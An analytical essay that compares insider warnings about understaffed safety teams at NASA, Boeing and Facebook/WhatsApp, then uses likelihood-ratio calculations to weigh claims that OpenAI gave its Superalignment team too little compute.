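In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was creating the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. To save money, the agency was about to drop much of a system in which government and contractor engineers checked each other's work. Garcia wrote that only someone with "a hidden agenda or fear of losing his job" would deny the danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also describes how Bryan O'Connor, who ran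 the shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned after failing to stop NASA from moving the programme's management to Johnson Space Center, which he called "a safety issue". Later, Kennedy's director threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially those who worked on safety.

NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, dismissed such warnings. He told an audience in 1994 that whenever he asked for cuts, people said they would affect shuttle safety, and "I think that's a bunch of crap". Three assessments supported him. A review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency. NASA's own review concluded that it could cut 5,900 more people without compromising safety. An advisory committee under the veteran flight director Christopher Kraft called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended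 a smaller safety organisation.

The board published the number of people who worked on the shuttle.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including contractors | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at Kennedy | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA employees at Marshall | 874 | 337 | −61% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

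These figures confirm that the cuts were very large, but none of them, including the 90 per cent, is a figure for safety staff. Headquarters lost people partly because NASA moved the programme's management to Texas, and a single large contractor took over many of the jobs that government employees had done. The programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, which is better evidence that the programme as a whole shrank.

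The first independent check favoured NASA. In November 1996 the agency's outside safety panel, which had strongly criticised the Kraft report a year earlier, concluded that streamlining the shuttle programme had not created "unacceptable flight or ground risks". At the time, this was a reasonable ground for giving Garcia's claim less weight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that the panel's passing grades "proved temporary". The panel had reported when the new contract was only just coming into force, and before experienced engineers left.

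After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, Goldin asked another team to investigate. In March 2000 it reported that the shuttle's safety processes were eroding, mainly because of "the reduction in allocated resources and appropriate staff", and that only one person covered some important technical areas. NASA's leaders had already accepted that the cuts had gone too far. They stopped cutting before they reached their target and arranged to hire several hundred people. This showed that the insiders were largely right about staffing, three years before the loss of Columbia and without a disaster.

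In 2003 the board went further, saying that the shuttle's safety apparatus suffered from "chronic understaffing", among other faults, and that the programme's manager had a safety staff of one. It also criticised the shuttle programme for buying safety services from NASA's field centres, which meant the programme paid the salaries of the people who were supposed to oversee it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had pointed this out in 1990 and suggested paying for safety centrally, but NASA never did. At Johnson, one official held four roles across three levels of the organisation and was expected to assess his own activities independently.

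A safety team with plenty of money can still be weak if the managers it criticises decide each year or quarter whether it gets more. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's Superalignment team was in much the same position and had to argue for its compute.

The board's findings supported some of the insiders' claims more than others. The board agreed with Garcia that the new contract had made the safety system weaker and more complex. But it blamed the accident largely on managers who had grown used to foam strikes and didn't pursue the engineers' concerns about this one, so a second team of engineers at Kennedy might not have saved Columbia. The board also didn't share Garcia's view of why people defended the cuts. It wrote that checks and balances had eroded "slowly and unintentionally", and it credited Goldin, who had a shrinking budget and a space station to build, with many positive changes.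 *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the board traced the strain on resources to decisions by the White House and Congress as well as NASA headquarters.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

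Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle. In June 2018, four months before the first 737 MAX crash, he emailed the head of the 737 programme and recommended shutting down the production line. He described exhausted workers, late parts and heavy pressure to keep to the schedule, and wrote that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Boeing kept the line running. After he testified to Congress in December 2019, the company called any link between his concerns and the crashes unfounded, and pointed out that no authority investigating the crashes had found one.

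The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. In its final report of September 2020, the committee's Democratic staff treated Pierson's warnings as credible and concluded that production pressure had jeopardised safety, which supported his account of conditions in the factory.

His suggestion that those conditions helped to cause the crashes remains disputed. Ethiopian investigators concluded in 2022 that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production had caused the sensor to fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed and thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Both bodies had the flight data, so even a full investigation may not establish what a shortage or a rushed schedule caused.

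The committee also obtained a survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had commissioned it in 2016, before either crash, and it recorded the views of people who had stayed at the company and said nothing in public. Among respondents, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. However, most didn't say they had perceived such pressure, and the survey doesn't show how many more employees the work required.

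Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had worked on flight deck systems, filed an internal complaint in 2019. He alleged that managers had rejected a system for cross-checking the aircraft's airspeed and sensor data because of its cost and the additional pilot training it might have required. Boeing replied in general terms that it had rigorous processes for considering employees' concerns. Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be certain the system would have prevented the crashes.

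The House committee's evidence supports his account of the incentive. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Investigators usually have to guess at motives, but here they had written evidence of a financial one. The contract doesn't prove why a particular manager turned down a particular system, but it's far stronger evidence than a colleague's impression that the company cared more about money.

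John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that assembles the 787. He said that workers under pressure had taken defective parts from the area where Boeing kept them, that metal shavings lay near wiring, and that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he had tested didn't work. Boeing denied compromising safety. In 2017 the FAA found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, which confirmed part of his first claim. It also required Boeing to clear shavings from aircraft before delivery. Boeing said it had found some faulty oxygen bottles but had not installed any. It is still unclear how many defective parts ended up on passenger aircraft.

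The Department of Labor, however, rejected Barnett's claim that Boeing had retaliated against him. He was giving evidence in his appeal when he died in March 2024. The authorities ruled his death a suicide.

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's body, which left small gaps that could wear out the aircraft early. Boeing had already acknowledged problems with such gaps and had halted most 787 deliveries for over a year while it dealt with them. But it called Salehpour's claims about the danger inaccurate, saying it had found no fatigue in the body of a test airframe after 165,000 simulated flights, or in the older aircraft it had inspected. The gaps were real, but whether they threaten the aircraft is an engineering question that Salehpour's honesty and inside position don't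 settle.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it. The next month, a group of experts that Congress had told the FAA to set up reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and its staff. It also found doubts among employees that they could report problems without retaliation. These findings fit what Pierson and Barnett had described, but they concern culture, so they only indirectly support a claim that quality teams had too few people.

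### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook is a closer match for an AI company than NASA or Boeing because no crash prompted an investigation of it. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on its civic integrity team, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to regulators, Congress and the press in 2021. She told a Senate subcommittee that October that Facebook consistently understaffed the teams that worked against espionage, influence operations and terrorism, and she blamed this on the company's habit of putting profit before safety.

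One of her documents showed how Facebook divided its budget for time spent classifying misinformation. According to the New York Times, 87 per cent went to the United States and 13 per cent to the rest of the world, although North America had only about 10 per cent of daily users. If those shares are right, Facebook budgeted roughly 60 times as much of this time for each American user as for each user elsewhere ((87 ÷ 10) ÷ (13 ÷ 90)).

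Facebook answered that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries. This objection is fair, since the budget covered one kind of work and a full count might have shown a smaller gap. But Facebook didn't publish that count, and more often cited its totals of 40,000 people working on safety and security and $13 billion spent since 2016.

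Those totals are impressive and could both be correct, but they don't show how Facebook divided the work between countries or whether the teams Haugen named had enough staff. The company's revenue from 2016 to 2020 was about $280 billion, so $13 billion was less than 5 per cent of it. Neither figure measures what the work required, so neither can show whether the spending was enough.

Later court records gave some support to a related claim. In 2023, US states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over harm to young users. Documents unsealed that November showed that Nick Clegg, one of its most senior executives, had written to Mark Zuckerberg in 2021 that a lack of investment was holding back the company's work on users' wellbeing. His message is strong evidence that this shortage was real, because he wrote it before Haugen testified and was asking for resources rather than making a case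 against the company. It doesn't confirm her claims about counter-espionage or spending abroad, which concerned different teams.

Her claim about motive is still disputed. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that it was "just not true" that Facebook put profit ahead of safety. The records show that executives refused or delayed some requests, but a company that can't fund every request will always have records like these. To show that profit was the reason, an investigator would need to know what else the money went to and how the executives compared the options.

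Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that the company had far too few people working on security for a service of WhatsApp's size, and that Meta had punished him for raising these concerns. Meta said it had fired him for poor performance and that he was distorting its work. It also disputed his seniority and pointed out that the Department of Labor had dismissed his retaliation complaint.

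His staffing claim remains an allegation. It should be easy to check, because Meta knows how many security engineers it employed and which of its staff could open users' data. But a court could decide his case, like Kim's against xAI, without ruling on either point.

### Which claims held up

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the time from the insider's warning to the first public finding that substantially supported it.

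| Insider | What held up | What failed or remains disputed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebeling and Boisjoly, 1985 | The seal team lacked people and support | Whether more staff would have prevented the accident | 8 months |
| Garcia, 1995 | The cuts weakened NASA's safety checks | That defenders of the cuts were dishonest or afraid | About 4½ years |
| Pierson, 2018 | Pressure and overwork in the factory | A link to the crashes | 27 months |
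| Barnett, 2017 | Lost defective parts; metal shavings | Retaliation; faulty oxygen systems in service | Within a year |
| Salehpour, 2024 | Gaps in the 787's body, which Boeing had already admitted | Whether they are dangerous | Not confirmed |
| Haugen, 2021 | Uneven spending, according to Facebook's own document | The full size of the gap; profit as the motive | Partial support after 2 years |
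| Baig, 2025 | Nothing yet | Understaffing; retaliation | Not confirmed |

Claims about the amount of staff, time or money held up better than claims about motive, which is consistent with the hotline figures. But investigators often agreed that there was a shortage and disagreed about what it had caused. The Rogers Commission and the House committee reviewed the same evidence about the joint and gave the cuts in safety staff different weight. So even if an AI company gave its safety team too little compute, it doesn't follow that the shortage made a model dangerous.

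The insiders whose claims held up best had usually made them in a memo or email asking for something before anything went wrong. They worked close to the problem and described it in checkable terms, such as 8 to 10 engineers or a particular set of missing parts. Seniority seems to have mattered less. Ebeling was a middle manager at a contractor, while the head of the shuttle programme resigned over an organisational change whose effect on safety is still hard to isolate.

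The organisations' own routine records did more to settle these cases than the number of people who complained. NASA's workforce tables, Boeing's survey and Clegg's email all came from people who weren't trying to embarrass their employer. NASA had to give Congress its budgets every year, and the FAA could inspect Boeing's factories, but nobody outside OpenAI has a similar right to see how it divides its chips.

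An adequate safety team is also harder to define at an AI company. An aircraft needs a known number of inspections, so an auditor can count how many the inspectors missed. No standard specifies how many chips the Superalignment team's research required. Investigators could much more easily establish whether the team got what OpenAI promised it than whether it got enough.

The shuttle and 737 MAX failures forced outsiders to investigate, but AI companies may not have an accident that outsiders can examine. If an under-resourced safety team fails to discover how to control a future model, the result might be a harm that nobody can trace to the missing research, or no harm at all for years. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI invited it, and it studied how the agents behaved rather than how OpenAI funded its safety staff.

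Confirmation would probably also come too late to help the team. Among the cases above in which investigators upheld a complaint about staffing, the fastest took eight months, and it was that fast only because seven people had died and the president had appointed a commission within a week. The Superalignment team existed for ten months. If its members had complained publicly in its first quarter and waited as long as Garcia did, they would not have had an answer until 2028.

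## Combining the evidence into a judgment

Two careful readers can agree on every fact about the Superalignment team and still reach different conclusions if one treats Kahn's six anonymous sources as six independent pieces of evidence and the other treats them as one. If both write down, as a number, how much weight they give each piece of evidence, they can see exactly where they disagree.

### The odds calculation

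Suppose there are 200 claims that a safety team is short of compute, and half of them are true. The odds that any one of them is true are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a leaked email seems to support the claim in 60 of the true cases and in 20 of the false ones, where someone has misread it. Of the 80 claims with an email, 60 are true, so the odds for those claims are 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

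The email tripled the odds because it was three times as likely to turn up if the claim was true (60 per cent against 20 per cent). That multiple is called the likelihood ratio, and the whole method is one line:

final odds = starting odds × the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

A probability p is equivalent to odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o are equivalent to a probability of o / (o + 1). Here is an invented case in which the reader starts at 40 per cent.

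| Step | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.67 | 40% |
| A leaked email supports the claim | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The company denies it and gives figures | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| An engineer who schedules the chips confirms it | 4 | 4 | 80% |

A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, while a ratio of 1 doesn't change how likely the claim is. A lot of evidence that sounds damning has a ratio of about 1.

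### Sources who share what they know

The most common error is to multiply the likelihood ratios of sources who aren't independent. Suppose six people say that a team was starved, and each is twice as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false. If each found out separately, the combined ratio is 2⁶, or 64, which would move a reader from even odds to 98 per cent.

If all six are repeating what one team lead told them, they will say the same thing whether the lead was right or wrong. Their accounts together carry the same 2 to 1 weight as the lead's alone, and perhaps a little more, since one of them might have noticed if the story didn't fit her own work. The reader's estimate then comes to about 67 per cent.

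Most real groups fall somewhere between these cases. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one street, and their usual correction works here as a rule of thumb. Guess how much of the sources' knowledge is common to all of them, as a number s between 0 and 1. Then

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × s)

and the combined ratio is one source's ratio raised to that power. For six sources at 2 to 1 each:

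| Shared knowledge (s) | Effective number of sources | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The combined ratio falls quickly even when the overlap is small. At 0.5, a hundred sources count as fewer than two.

A reader can estimate s from where each person learned the fact. s is low if each person asked for chips and got a separate answer, and high if they all quote a percentage from the same slide. Disagreement about details suggests a lower s, because people who had agreed on a story would tell it the same way. A reader who has no idea can use 0.5.

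### Two claims about the Superalignment team

People who say OpenAI "starved" the Superalignment team may be making either of two claims. The shortfall claim is that the team got far less than 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To make this testable, we can define "far less" as under half of that share, or under 10 units a year if the secured compute was 100. The intent claim is that leaders kept the team short on purpose, because they didn't value its work or wanted to weaken it.

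The shortfall claim can be true even if OpenAI broke no promise, since the pledge can be read in several ways. Even Leike worded it loosely in the month of the pledge. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, he said the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". His correction supports OpenAI's later argument that it had promised compute to a problem and not to a team.

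Insiders' claims that they got much less than promised belong near the top of the 35 to 65 per cent range, so the shortfall claim starts at 50 to 65 per cent (odds between 1 and 1.86). Claims about motive start at 20 to 40 per cent (odds between 0.25 and 0.67), assuming the shortfall was real. These figures already account for one insider's complaint, so only five of Kahn's six sources count as further evidence.

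Every ratio in this table is a judgment rather than a measurement. The intent column assumes the shortfall was real and shows only whether the evidence makes it more likely that the shortfall was deliberate.

| Evidence | Shortfall: low to high | Intent: low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Five more anonymous sources, May 2024: nowhere near a fifth; requests refused; worse after November 2023 | 2.5 to 12 | 1.1 to 2 |
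| Leike's posts: sometimes short of compute; "shiny products" came first | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a dismissed team member: OpenAI didn't keep the commitment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| The New Yorker's four sources, April 2026: 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on old chips | 1.3 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Murati's reported reply that the commitment was never realistic | 1.1 to 2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
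| OpenAI has published no figure for the team | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Kwon and Altman: OpenAI is keeping its pledge | 0.7 to 1 | 1 |
| Other safety researchers left in 2024 | 1 to 1.1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Other outlets repeated the May 2024 article | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI was short of chips for research generally | 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Leaders said they preferred other kinds of safety work | 1 | 1.2 to 2 |
| A company lawyer asked about the team's loyalty | 1 | 1 to 1.4 |

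The ratios for the five anonymous sources come from the formula for shared knowledge. The low ratio assumes that each source is worth 2 to 1 and that they share 70 per cent of what they know. The high ratio assumes 3 to 1 each and 30 per cent shared. The New Yorker's sources count for less because some of them may be among the five, but their figure leaves a wide margin for error. Even with 2 per cent of OpenAI's total, the team would have reached 10 units a year only if that total had grown within ten months to 500, five times what OpenAI had secured in July 2023.

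Aschenbrenner's account strengthens the claim that OpenAI's safety team was short of resources, but weakens the claim that the company intended this. Soon after OpenAI dismissed him, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had used the commitment to recruit people and then had not kept it. He didn't accuse anyone of wanting the team to fail, and instead explained that "there was always something more urgent than long-term safety research". Because he had a grievance and had turned down nearly $1 million in equity so that he could speak freely, he would probably have said so if he thought the shortfall was deliberate.

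He also gave Patel some evidence that points the other way. He said that a lawyer asked him before his dismissal whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and that neither he nor Leike had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Both statements rest only on his word so far. If they are accurate, OpenAI's leaders had a reason to distrust the team and may have done so.

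In an interview with The New Yorker that Tech Brew quotes, Altman admitted that much of traditional AI safety doesn't suit his "vibes". He and Brockman had also responded to Leike by emphasising tests of current models over theoretical work on later ones. An executive with those views might well turn down the safety team's requests on purpose, but he might also approve them grudgingly.

The shortage could also have innocent explanations. Brockman later admitted taking chips from research to serve customers, which suggests that safety researchers weren't the only ones short of compute, although he was describing March 2025. The team's plan also needed most of its compute in its later stages. Leike told Filan that once the team had an automated researcher, "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". Managers could reasonably have held chips back until then, though that wouldn't explain refusing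 chips for experiments that were ready to run.

Some evidence about OpenAI doesn't belong in the table. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) covers Murati's testimony that Altman had misled her about a safety review. The testimony matters for how far to trust Altman, but she was about as likely to give it if the team had 2 per cent of the compute as if it had 20.

### Multiplying the ratios

For the shortfall claim, the low starting odds and low ratios give

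1 × 2.5 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 3.3

or 77 per cent. The high ones give

1.86 × 12 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.1 = 414

or 99.8 per cent. Both ends are too extreme, because a reader would have to lean the same way on every line to reach them. A fair middle is the square root of the two multiplied together, which is about 37 to 1, or 97 per cent.

For the intent claim, multiplying the low figures gives odds of 0.058 and multiplying the high ones gives 6.7, with a middle value of 0.62. If the shortfall was real, these odds correspond to a probability of 5 to 87 per cent, with 38 per cent in the middle. Leaders can't have starved the team on purpose unless it went short, so this probability still has to be multiplied by the probability of the shortfall.

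| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 77% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Intent, if the shortfall was real | 5% | 38% | 87% |
| Intent | 4% | 37% | 87% |

The shortfall claim ends up much stronger than the claim about intent because nearly everything known about the case is more likely if the team went short. People on or near the team could see roughly what it was getting, and their estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion. Hardly any of them could see why managers refused their requests. Most of the evidence for the shortfall therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for intent, and the rest is split between supporting intent and counting against it.

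The five anonymous sources affect the shortfall result more than any other evidence, but the result doesn't depend on them alone. Without them, the middle estimate falls from 97 to 87 per cent. Using only the two groups of anonymous sources gives 93 per cent. Even a reader who starts at 35 per cent and uses the low ratio for every piece of evidence ends at 64 per cent.

No single line of evidence decides the intent claim, and the choice of starting probability matters more than any of them. The evidence does not show how often OpenAI refused other research teams, a fact that would outweigh everything else here. If OpenAI refused only this team, a likelihood ratio of 10 would be reasonable, and the middle estimate would rise from 37 to about 84 per cent. If it refused every team equally often, a ratio of 0.1 would lower the estimate to about 6 per cent.

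The strength of the claim that OpenAI starved the team on purpose also depends on what "on purpose" means. If it means only that leaders knew the team was short of chips and still refused it more, the reports of routine refusals support the claim directly, and it is nearly as strong as the shortfall claim. Many people who argue about this may be disagreeing about what the phrase means.

### One anonymous post

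Most claims come with far less evidence. Suppose an anonymous account posts that a lab's safety team is "tiny", and nothing else is known.

The post doesn't show that its writer was in a position to know, and "tiny" could mean four people or forty. The claim should therefore start below the usual range, at about 33 per cent, or odds of 0.5. Those odds already account for the post itself, and even a thousand reposts would add no new evidence to multiply them by. The estimate therefore stays at about 33 per cent, and the whole assessment takes a minute.

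A quick search could improve the estimate more than further thought. A reader could define "tiny" as fewer than ten people and count the different employees named as authors on the lab's safety papers over the past year. Finding forty names might be a tenth as likely if the team is tiny as if it isn't, which would cut the probability to about 5 per cent. Finding four names and no job advertisements might be three times as likely if the team is tiny, which would raise the probability to 60 per cent. That ratio is no higher because some labs publish little of their safety work.

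### Wording the verdict

Readers remember the wording of a verdict better than the calculations behind it. The examples below concern a claim that a lab gave its safety team less than half the compute it had promised.

| Probability | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Above 95% | "The lab gave its safety team less than half of the promised compute." |
| 80 to 95% | "The lab very probably gave its safety team less than half of the promised compute." |
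| 60 to 80% | "The lab probably gave the team less than half, though the only sources are two former members." |
| 40 to 60% | "Former staff say the team got less than half. The public evidence doesn't settle it." |
| 20 to 40% | "A former employee says the team got less than half, but little else supports this so far." |
| Below 20% | "A former employee says the team got less than half, but the lab's usage records point the other way." |

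The wording of the verdict should match the middle estimate, or go one level lower if the low estimate is two levels below the middle one. If the range covers more than three levels, the verdict should be that the evidence doesn't settle the question, whatever the middle estimate is. The writer should also name the main evidence, so that readers can tell what would change the verdict.

By these rules, a fair verdict is that the Superalignment team very probably got less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. People who worked on or near the team told two publications that it got far less than a fifth, and OpenAI has not published a figure. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders meant to starve the team, because nobody has shown how they treated other teams' requests.

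### Errors that favour the critics, and errors that favour the company

Departures are weak evidence that a safety team is starved of resources, though critics often treat them as proof. Well-funded teams lose people too, so a list of names like the one Fortune published in August 2024 doesn't settle the question. If a starved team loses a senior researcher in 30 per cent of years and a well-funded one in 25 per cent, a departure is only 1.2 times as likely at the starved team. The person's reasons may also have nothing to do with resources. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Morales, 2026), for example, reports the exit of an employee whose complaint was about culture.

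Critics also count press repetition as corroboration. Quartz retold Kahn's article, credited Fortune's unnamed sources, and added only that OpenAI hadn't immediately responded to Quartz either. Shacknews retold it too, under the headline *OpenAI reportedly failed to keep promise to control potentially dangerous AI*, which turned a dispute about chips into a broken promise to control AI. Someone who read all three articles might think she had three sets of sources when she had only one.

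A grievance weakens an insider's complaint but doesn't disprove it, though a company's defenders tend to treat it as disproof. Suppose a dismissed employee would complain of a shortage 80 per cent of the time if there was one and 60 per cent of the time if there wasn't. His complaint would still have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A grievance moves the ratio towards 1, but the ratio falls below 1 only if he is more likely to complain when there is no shortage. So a reader may give Aschenbrenner's testimony very little weight, but his anger isn't evidence that the team had plenty of chips.

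Treating employees' silence as contentment also helps the company. In June 2024 Platformer wrote that "most employees seem content under the new regime" and noted that people still badly wanted to work at OpenAI. The employees may have been content, but staff who feared for their jobs or equity would have looked much the same from outside.

### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A critic could object that this method is guesswork made to look like measurement. Nobody knows that Leike's posts deserve a ratio of 1.1 to 1.5, and a reader who wants to condemn OpenAI can choose ratios that support that verdict. Small ratios are especially easy to abuse. Ten irrelevant facts given a ratio of 1.2 each multiply to more than 6, which is enough to raise a claim's probability from 50 to 86 per cent with no real evidence.

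The objection is right that nobody should publish "97 per cent" as if someone had measured it, so the model verdicts contain no percentages. A reader should also write down her ratios before she multiplies them, and set a ratio to 1 unless she can explain why the evidence would be less likely if the claim were false.

A reader who avoids numbers still has to guess. Someone who writes that "multiple sources confirm" a shortage has also guessed how much the sources overlap, perhaps without noticing, and hasn't told the reader. With a table, a defender of OpenAI can find the line he disputes and put in his own figure. If he halves the weight of Kahn's five sources, for example, the middle estimate for the shortfall falls only from 97 to 95 per cent.

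The ranges also show how uncertain the estimates are. A range of 4 to 87 per cent for intent means that the public evidence can't answer the question, and a confident paragraph about OpenAI's motives would hide that. The calculation can't allow for evidence that nobody has thought to look for, such as a shared pool of chips that the team used but its members didn't count.
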